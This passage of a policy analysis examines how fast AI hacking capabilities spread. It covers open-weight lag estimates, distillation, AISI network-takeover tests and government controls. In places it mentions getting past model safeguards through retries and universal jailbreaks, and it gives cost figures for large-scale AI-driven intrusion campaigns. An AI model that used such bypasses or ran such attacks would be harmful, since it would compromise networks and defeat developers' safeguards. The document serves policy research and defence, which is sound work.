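For someone with a small budget, this makes the performance effect much weaker than the headline rates imply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the results into a software gain of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. When the small-scale gain is combined with cheaper chips, cost falls 2.25-fold a year. At that rate, a $100 million capability would still cost about $4 million after four years, and making compute ten times more expensive would delay an outsider by 2.8 years.

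The findings also cast doubt on forecasts for capabilities that took an enormous training run to reach. The one-time switch to Transformers made such capabilities hundreds of times cheaper, but a company that trained a hacking model in 2026 was already using a Transformer, so its imitators cannot save money by switching. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured gain depends heavily on the starting point. A series of ever-larger modern models appears to gain about 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but has no yearly gain when compared with ordinary Transformers, because the modern models are always twice as efficient.

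But there is good evidence that costs kept falling after the switch to Transformers. Cunningham and colleagues report that, at a modest scale, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch does not explain this gain. Ho objects that Gundlach's team extrapolated from tiny experiments to training runs 100,000 times larger. Their biggest model had 29 million parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The team also left out most of what developers do after the initial training, such as teaching a model to reason through a problem before answering.

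Better data may account for much of the remaining progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared the model designs and training texts of 2019 with their modern replacements in small-scale experiments. The newer texts, which researchers select with far more sophisticated filters, appeared to help more than the newer designs. This fits the estimate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) that algorithms improve only about 1.6-fold a year if data and model size stay the same. Small developers can download some of the best filtered collections for free, but they cannot get the private data that leading companies spend billions of dollars on.

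For someone training a model from scratch without help from a stronger one, a software gain of 1.5-fold to 2.5-fold a year therefore seems a more reasonable assumption than tenfold. Making compute ten times more expensive would then delay them by 1.7 to 2.8 years.

### Do small developers catch up in the end?

Some of the same researchers argue that small developers will eventually catch up on many capabilities, however much the leaders spend. They call these developers' systems "meek models", after the biblical promise that the meek will inherit the earth. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose training budget stays fixed with one whose budget grows exponentially. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so both can eventually pass any given level of performance. If a measure of ability has a maximum, such as a 100% success rate,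 both approach it and the gap between them shrinks to nothing. If the measure has no maximum, the gap closes only if ability grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute).

Two measures of the same skill can therefore lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose each of the 32 steps required in AISI's simulated network has the same, independent chance of failure. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, so suppose also that the leader has 90 times as much as the follower.

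| Failure rate per step (follower / leader) | Chance of completing all 32 steps (follower / leader) | Number of steps each completes half the time (follower / leader) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% / 5% | 3% / 19% | 7 / 14 |
| 1% / 0.5% | 72% / 85% | 69 / 138 |
| 0.1% / 0.05% | 97% / 98% | 693 / 1,386 |

By the last row, the follower is practically as good as the leader at taking over this network. But the leader can still carry out operations twice as long, and the difference in length has grown from 7 steps to nearly 700.

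Which measure matters depends on the attack. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that much of the harm may come from crossing a fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through the main steps of making a biological weapon. Small developers would eventually cross it too, and controls on compute could only delay them. Other factors that help an attacker, such as the number of targets, the speed of an attack and the ability to adapt as a defender responds, have no obvious maximum, so a richer developer could stay ahead in them indefinitely.

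Catching up may take a long time, because the leaders' budgets are growing. *From AGI to ASI* puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fourfold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) at about fivefold. Compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, so fourfold growth in compute means spending rises about 2.7-fold. If the cost of a fixed level of capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes $100 million to reach today comes within a $1 million budget in 4.2 years. One that the leaders reach two years from now will cost them about $710 million and take another six years to come within the same budget. Savings that appear only at large scale have the same effect as faster growth in the leaders' budgets, which in this model delays the catch-up but does not prevent it.

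Secrecy also delays the fall in cost. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019, but published almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that private techniques matter more for smaller, cheaper models than for the most advanced ones, which owe more to scale. In the smaller models, private and shared techniques contribute equally to gains in efficiency. If efficiency rose tenfold a year and half of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, stayed private, outsiders would improve a little more than threefold a year. Fogelson and colleagues accept that secrecy could slow small developers substantially, but in their model it stops them only if shared progress ceases completely.

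Secrets also leak. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published only limited information. After OpenAI released its first model that reasons before answering, several other companies had their own within months. Researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and knowing that something is possible encourages others to try it. Those who try still have to pay for the experiments and the training run.

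### Copying instead of training

Distillation makes that training run cheaper, because the weaker model learns from finished answers instead of finding solutions by trial and error. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, into smaller models using about 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) of its output. Epoch AI thinks the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

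Larger students retain more of the teacher's ability. On a mathematics competition where DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation saves a developer several-fold in compute when matching a leading model's general ability, but probably not tenfold. The savings can be much larger for a narrow skill, which may be all an attacker needs, so this estimate could understate how much distillation helps to spread offensive capabilities.

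The delay formula can also be used to calculate how much sooner a capability arrives when it takes less compute to reproduce. If distillation cuts the compute needed fivefold and costs fall threefold a year, the capability arrives ln 5 / ln 3, or about 1.5 years, sooner. That cancels most of the 2.1-year delay from making compute ten times more expensive. But distillation requires access to the stronger model's answers, so a company can make it much harder by keeping its best model to itself or limiting it to selected customers.

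Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to pay to train it. A research group with $1 million can download a model with a $100 million capability the day another company releases it, so the 4.2 years given by the formula is only the longest the group might have to wait. In 2026 the wait has usually been much shorter. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. Companies with large budgets train these open-weight models, so the access effect matters mainly because it increases the number of companies that can afford to train one and give it away.

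### The cost of running many copies

Whoever downloads a model must still pay to run it, and new capabilities often start out expensive to use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that much of the recent progress on difficult tests has required costlier models, but that the price of running a model at any given level of performance falls about five- to tenfold a year. Developers can make running costs fall faster by spending more on training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that training with 10 to 100 times as much compute can make a model about ten times cheaper to run. If the developer then publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them gets the lower running costs without paying for the training.

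An attacker can also make up for a weaker model by paying for more attempts. If AISI's results reflect true success rates of 10% for Kimi K3 and 30% for Mythos Preview, and the attempts are independent, Kimi K3 needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one takeover, about three times as many as the seven Mythos Preview needs. This works when failed attempts have no consequences, but against a real company, each one might alert the defenders.

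Running costs limit the scale of an attack more than they limit access to the capability. Martin reported that each successful attack by Kimi K3's successor cost $42, so a criminal can easily afford to break into one weakly defended network. Breaking into 100,000 of them would cost $4.2 million, a large sum for a gang but not for a state. If the price fell fivefold a year, the same campaign would cost about $170,000 two years later. A state or a well-funded defender could still run far more copies of the same downloaded model at once than a gang could.

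## How far freely downloadable models trail restricted ones

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Defenders with access to the closed model have roughly that long to prepare before attackers can download an equally capable model. Most estimates from 2026 fall between three and seven months. They differ because researchers tested different skills, compared different models and counted from different dates.

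### AISI's tests

AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking ability in July 2026. It used 70 narrow tasks in areas such as web security and cryptography. Of these, 18 need only a general technical background, 8 need more than ten years of security experience, and the rest fall in between. Each model got five attempts at every task. AISI then looked for closed models with success rates similar to those of the open models and compared their release dates.

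The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. At all four levels of difficulty it did about as well as the best closed models from February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, so it was four months behind. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched a closed model that was five months older.

The lag was longer on "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's model did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when it was new. AISI gives this comparison less weight because AISI has far fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls partway through a network lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

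Overall, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed restricted ones by four to seven months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. Safeguards did little to hinder AISI, which needed only a few retries when V4-Pro occasionally refused a task.

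In December, AISI compared Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, the restricted Anthropic model from June, on three networks with better security than "The Last Ones". "Doing Life" is a small company network that follows basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine. In "Doing Life Advanced", the attacker starts outside the network without a password, and the machines run up-to-date software. AISI planted a route through both of these networks but none through "Zero Energy", where a security review found no known way in. The results below are from Faisal (2026), *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

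| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 takeovers in 10 attempts, average step 20 of 23 | 2 takeovers in 10 attempts, average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 takeover in 10 attempts | No takeovers, best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | No takeovers in 12 attempts | No takeovers in 12 attempts |

These samples are small. At the 95% confidence level, three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with about 3% to 56%. The test therefore shows that the two models are roughly comparable, but it could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. The failures on Zero Energy are also less conclusive than they look, since a model that succeeded one time in five would still fail 12 times in a row about 7% of the time.

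AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test and used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it. The results therefore compare what the models can do. Someone trying to misuse the models would find a larger gap between them, because Anthropic monitors Mythos 5 and blocks dangerous requests.

A week before this test, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that two OpenAI models, again with their safeguards off, took over the hardest network in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A setup error had given it a head start. Kimi K3.1 Pro had thus caught up with the best models of June about four and a half months after Mythos 5 came out, but it was clearly behind the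 best models of December.

### Why the estimates differ

Other groups have measured the lag with different tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares open and closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, which combines about fifteen tests, most of which involve writing exploits. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, base their estimate on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes half the time.

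| Source | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | "The Last Ones" | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Faisal, December 2026 | Three harder networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4.5 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | Length of hacking tasks | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
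| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Index of general ability | Best models since January | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Open-weight models tend to trail restricted ones further in hacking than in general ability. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a general index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. But Kimi K3.1 Pro could not take over Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra could. The lag in general ability grew from three months in Epoch AI's estimate of October 2025 to four in May 2026, while AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking shrank.

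The lag also varies between hacking skills. The test of Chrome flaws that UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 in July also awards credit for partial progress towards an exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 24.4% and the leading American models 76.2% on average, according to The Decoder. The gap is wide even though Kimi K3 could sometimes take over "The Last Ones". The institutes based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on this test alone, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models.

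Even on a single test, the lag depends on what counts as matching. Kimi K3 first completed a full takeover of the test network "The Last Ones" three months after Mythos Preview did. Its average progress lagged by more than three months, because in July it was still below the average Mythos Preview had reached in April. It was further behind again in reliability, since the best closed models had by then completed the network in six and seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 in only one.

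The estimated lag also depends on which closed models are used for comparison. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking ability. AISI's July estimate matched open-weight models to closed ones from before that jump, and AISI warned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would make the same jump. Kimi K3.1 Pro's result in December is the first good evidence that they can, at least in attacks on small networks.

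The measured lag can vary by several months depending on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it drops. If every new open-weight model is four months behind when it appears, and one appears every three months, the lag swings between four and seven months even though the pace of progress never changes. AISI measures from one release to another. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch AI's estimate for hacking as a comparison between today's best open-weight model and the closed models of six to seven months ago, which would tend to give a longer lag than AISI's method. Epoch AI also published its estimate before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were available.

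Finally, the scores are uncertain. On Epoch AI's general index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 eight months earlier, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158.2. Taken literally, the range is consistent with a lag of more than eight months or no lag at all. Much of the uncertainty probably affects all the scores alike and cancels out in a comparison, but a one-month difference between two estimates of the lag means little.

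### What release dates leave out

A closed developer has a model before releasing it, so its staff are further ahead of the public than the lag suggests. Defenders can start preparing only once they can use the model or at least learn what it can do.

Some attackers may not have to wait for an open-weight model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in the month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it took over the network "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the promised head start for defenders was disappearing faster than expected. GPT-5.5 was a closed model with safeguards that attackers first had to get around. By the summer, according to UK AISI and CAISI, four publicly released closed models could take over the whole network.

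Release dates also don't reflect how hard users work to get results from a model. AISI did not tune the open-weight models for its tests and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Effort can matter a great deal. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex could complete tasks of about 3.1 hours half the time. When the researchers gave it a budget of 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. The length of such tasks that frontier models can complete has recently doubled every 5.7 months, so the larger budget had the same effect as about ten months of progress, which is longer than the whole lag between open-weight and closed models. The model in that experiment was closed, and an open-weight model that tends to stall might gain less. But Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, got GLM-5.3 to produce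 working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each.

Users can also train an open-weight model further. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training (training after the initial run). Kimi K3's weights had been public since the summer, so another organisation with enough computing power and expertise could have attempted the same.

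Like "The Last Ones", the three networks in the December test had no live defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They also lacked cloud services, which many real companies use. These omissions make every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-run company, but their effect on the lag is unclear. Open-weight models are further behind in practice than on the test networks if the best closed models are also better at avoiding detection, but the lag is about the same if defenders stop all models equally often.

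The estimates for hacking also cannot be applied to other dangerous skills, as AISI says explicitly. The December test did not even cover exploit writing, where Kimi K3 had been weakest. Estimating how soon an open-weight model could help someone make a biological weapon requires separate tests. A general index is not enough, because a model can do well on average and badly at one particular skill.

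### A steady lag and rising ability

AISI concluded in December that the lag had broadly held since July, but that openly available models had become more capable. Task lengths show how both can be true. In February 2026 the best closed models had a 50% success rate on hacking tasks about 3.2 hours long. If that length doubled every 5.7 months and open-weight models were 5.7 months behind, they would have managed about 1.6 hours. If both trends continued for a little under a year, enough for two more doublings, closed models would reach about 13 hours and open-weight models about 6.4. The lag would still be 5.7 months, but anyone could download a model that handled tasks four times as long as in February 2026.

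Results on the test networks are similar. In June the best open-weight model reached only step 11 of "The Last Ones" on average. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which sometimes took over a better-protected network from the outside. A steady lag therefore meets a frontier target, but a fixed-capability target still fails once the lag has passed. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to gain the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. That fits a lag of four to seven months, since GPT-6 Astra was already available in October 2026.

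### The lag as a decision

The lag depends partly on what developers are able to build and partly on what they choose to publish. According to Maier, Moonshot noticed that its model became better at exploiting flaws as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Part of the improvement came from security material in its general training data, and part from security tasks later in training. Moonshot removed both for the public version. On the company's own test of exploit writing, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the problems within three attempts, while the published version solved 81.0%.

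The filtering doubled the failure rate, but the model still solves four problems in five. It also means Moonshot has had a better hacking model than the one it published, so the company's own lag is somewhat shorter than the measured one.

Moonshot says it does not want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Outsiders cannot check this comparison because it uses Moonshot's internal test. If the company keeps to its principle, it amounts to a voluntary minimum lag. But the limit is set relative to the frontier, so the level of ability Moonshot is willing to publish will rise as closed developers release stronger models. If a closed developer released its models later, Moonshot would also have to wait longer before it felt free to publish.

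Developers also choose when to publish a model's weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service in late October and promised the weights by 4 November. Before publishing them, it could still have monitored users or cancelled the release. Anyone who wanted a private copy had to wait until nearly five months after Mythos 5.

Only a few companies decide whether to publish the leading open-weight models. Three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, built all of those in the hacking comparisons. Raschka also measured Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released in December, and found it 177 days behind the frontier in general ability, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the Chinese companies stopped publishing and Amazon's models became the best available, the lag on that measure would eventually rise from about three months to about six.

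## What controls can delay, and what they cost

Moonshot decided for itself when to publish its model and how much hacking skill to remove. Governments can try to force longer delays by restricting chips, making developers guard their weights, stopping distillation, reviewing models before release or limiting the publication of weights. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments tried or proposed versions of most of these controls. The documented delays lasted days or weeks. The controls that might achieve more have not been measured well.

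### A programme aimed at rogue actors

Hendrycks and colleagues offer a detailed plan for nonproliferation, separate from the threat of sabotage meant to restrain great powers. They consider rogue actors less predictable than great powers, so their plan aims to limit what these actors can do, whatever they intend.

The plan has three parts. Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and stopping smugglers. Information security means protecting model weights and research ideas from thieves and leakers. AI security means building safeguards into models and checking who uses them, so that nobody can use a developer's own service to prepare an attack.

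Hendrycks and colleagues expect chip controls, security for model weights and developers' safeguards each to fail sometimes, and rely on the others to make up for it. Only 0.8% of attempts would get past all three if each independently stopped 80%, but they are not independent, because someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't need to steal weights or get past the developer's safeguards. That leaves only the chip controls, and renting a server may be enough to get around those. The plan therefore depends on the weights of dangerous models staying unpublished, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of models above certain levels of ability, such as an expert virologist's.

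### Chip controls

Chip controls work against developers who want to train their own models. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, and even trusted buyers would have to report every time they resold or moved the chips. Inspectors would visit data centres, tamper-evident cameras would show whether the chips were still there, and officials would verify the disposal of old ones.

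Chipmakers could also update the software built into the chips. A chip can estimate its location by timing signals to known landmarks. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within about 150 kilometres of the landmark. The software could disable a chip located in the wrong country, require the chip to get regular permission from a trusted authority, or block connections to unapproved chips so that smugglers could not assemble a large cluster.

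The US government already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but some chips still get through. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder. The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?* describes new US Commerce Department guidance meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through subsidiaries in other countries. The guidance covers only future purchases, so existing data centres can keep running, and experts still worry about front companies.

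Nobody knows how much delay these controls cause, but the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models suggests an upper limit. Open-weight models from the leading Chinese developers trail the best closed models by roughly four to seven months. If those developers would not have overtaken American companies without the controls, the controls have delayed them by at most that long. The controls probably explain only part of the gap, since American companies also have more money and a head start.

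Any such delay affects everyone waiting for the next Chinese open-weight model, including terrorists. But chip controls have little direct effect on terrorists, because a small group would download a model and rent a server. A location check accurate to within about a hundred kilometres would only confirm that the server was in a permitted country. Toner is also pessimistic about using such features against terrorists, although she thinks they might help the United States and China verify an agreement on advanced AI.

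### Protecting weights from theft

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly recommend ordinary security to prevent theft and leaks: stronger logins, access only for staff who need it, programmes to detect disloyal insiders, and government help with background checks and test break-ins. They want developers to be able to keep out well-funded terrorist groups and stop employees from leaking a model on principle.

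They consider it implausible to keep out a superpower's intelligence services. Doing so could take years of extreme effort, and developers would lose many of their best people. They write that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that many other researchers would struggle to get a security clearance.

Their plan for great powers also requires rivals to be able to observe and sabotage each other's projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let foreign governments in. Models that can hack make that balance harder to strike, because a criminal group with a good one can attempt break-ins that used to require an intelligence service.

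The lag of open-weight models again gives a rough ceiling on the delay from guarding weights. If a thief had put the weights of Mythos 5 online when Anthropic released it in June, anyone could have had its skill at attacking networks about five months before Kimi K3.1 Pro was available to download. Guarding the weights therefore delayed the spread of that skill by about five months at most, and not at all if no capable thief was trying to steal them. The ceiling is higher for skills in which open-weight models are further behind, such as writing exploits for Chrome. The absence of known thefts is weak evidence that security works, because an intelligence service would keep a successful theft secret.

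### Action against distillation

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Kratsios had already accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

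Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It describes increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on the outputs of American ones. This practice, called distillation, could undercut the chip controls. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

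An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Blocking distillation could lengthen the lag substantially if the official is right, but would achieve much less if the others are. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and the effect can't be measured from their remarks.

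The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain little advanced hacking. That would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly on the Chrome exploits. If so, a developer can keep others from copying a dangerous skill by having its model refuse to demonstrate it, without identifying who is collecting the answers.

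Later evidence suggests this protection does not last. Moonshot attributed its next model's hacking skill to training on security material and tasks, so a developer can evidently teach a model to hack without a stronger model's help. By December that model had caught up with Mythos 5 at attacking small networks.

Stopping distillation altogether would require companies to watch what their customers ask and to block those who seem to be collecting answers, some of whom will be legitimate heavy users. American companies also benefit from borrowing. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

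### Safeguards on a developer's service

The AI security measures in Hendrycks and colleagues' plan apply to people who use a model through its developer. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters questions and answers, and adds "circuit breakers", which interrupt the model when its internal activity resembles work on weapons. Identity checks would let a verified virologist ask questions that an anonymous user could not, and the developer could ban people who tried to get around the safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues would presume developers partly liable when someone uses their models to cause serious harm. They reject licensing developers because good practice changes every year and most government agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

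Evidence on how well safeguards work is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues cite AI systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get past their safeguards before anyone succeeded. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", which work for requests in general rather than just one, in models from xAI and Google. The developer of a closed model can at least fix a weakness once someone reports it.

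The same article describes tests by SaferAI, another nonprofit, in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused hacking tasks so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the test. The open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Even perfect safeguards on a closed model therefore delay an attacker only until an open-weight model is equally capable.

### Government review before release

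On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government relaxed the controls after working with the company for two weeks (Fortune 2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

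Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary. Amazon had apparently reported a way around the model's safeguards, and the government acted without formal testing or an agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether export law, which the department used, covers access to a model running on a company's own computers.

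On 26 June OpenAI also held back a model, releasing GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government knew who the partners were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

On 2 June, after Mythos Preview's hacking skill caused alarm, President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), a group led by the National Security Agency was to design it, and developers would give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted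 that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The text of the president's order disclaims any licensing requirement. An article in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed one without authority from Congress.

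The best-documented delays from any control are 12 days for GPT-5.6, 19 for Anthropic's models, and perhaps up to 30 for future models under the framework. They did not stop Moonshot from releasing Kimi K3 in July. The framework reportedly does not cover open-weight models so far. Reviewing closed models delays open-weight ones only if their developers depend on the closed release, for example because they distil from it or, like Moonshot, promise to stay behind models that are already public.

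Delaying a closed model for review can shorten the time some defenders have to prepare if the date of the open-weight release does not change. Suppose a closed model is ready in January and an equally capable open-weight model will appear in June. A hospital that gets access in January has five months to use the closed model to find and fix its own weaknesses. If a review delays general access until February, the hospital has four. The review helps only if officials and selected defenders use the extra month well enough to make up for the time other defenders lose.

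### Limits on publishing weights

Limits on publishing model weights target the fastest way offensive capabilities spread, but neither Washington nor Beijing has yet used one to keep a dangerous model private. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled exports, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. US law is also a serious obstacle. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. It is also unclear whether weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks that any licensing system should include free-speech protections whether or not they do.

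An American limit would also achieve little by itself while Chinese companies publish the most capable open-weight models. If the United States had banned Amazon's Ergo, for example, people could still have downloaded the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro.

China's government therefore has more influence over the lag, and it has begun to create the rules it would need to use that influence. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed prohibiting the export of 14 technologies and restricting the export of 26 others, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, including language models, agents and computing clusters. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

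According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), Beijing would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but would control whether companies could transfer the technology or run it on servers abroad. These controls address misuse better than the American order of June did, because a company that offers a model as a service can withdraw access later.

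So far, the Chinese procedure has caused little visible delay. By 22 October, six days after the proposal, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights appeared in November. The proposed revision exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, but also described the revision as routine management of technology trade.

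Chinese officials would face opposition at home if they began refusing registrations. People in the industry warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and limit the adoption of Chinese AI abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

### Do the United States and China share an interest?

Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China both have reason to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, just as the United States has reason to want Russia to keep track of its nuclear material. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to help secure Russian nuclear and chemical weapons, for its own protection. They suggest that if Washington treated advanced chips with similar care, it might persuade Beijing to do the same.

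Participants in a US-Chinese expert dialogue broadly agree in the four essays of Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. Kyle Chan proposes common rules on what models may help with, so that attackers cannot simply use whichever country's models are less restricted. He also wants the two governments to share information about people who try to misuse models, and to set up an emergency line in case a terrorist group makes its attack look like the other country's work. In September 2026 the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios.

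Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese contributors, thinks cooperation between the two countries is necessary but far from sufficient. The nuclear nonproliferation treaty kept weapons from terrorists indirectly, by making governments responsible for the institutions, companies and individuals under their control. It also relied on the scarcity of the materials needed for nuclear weapons, and AI does not require scarce materials. Attackers would also move to whichever country had the weakest rules.

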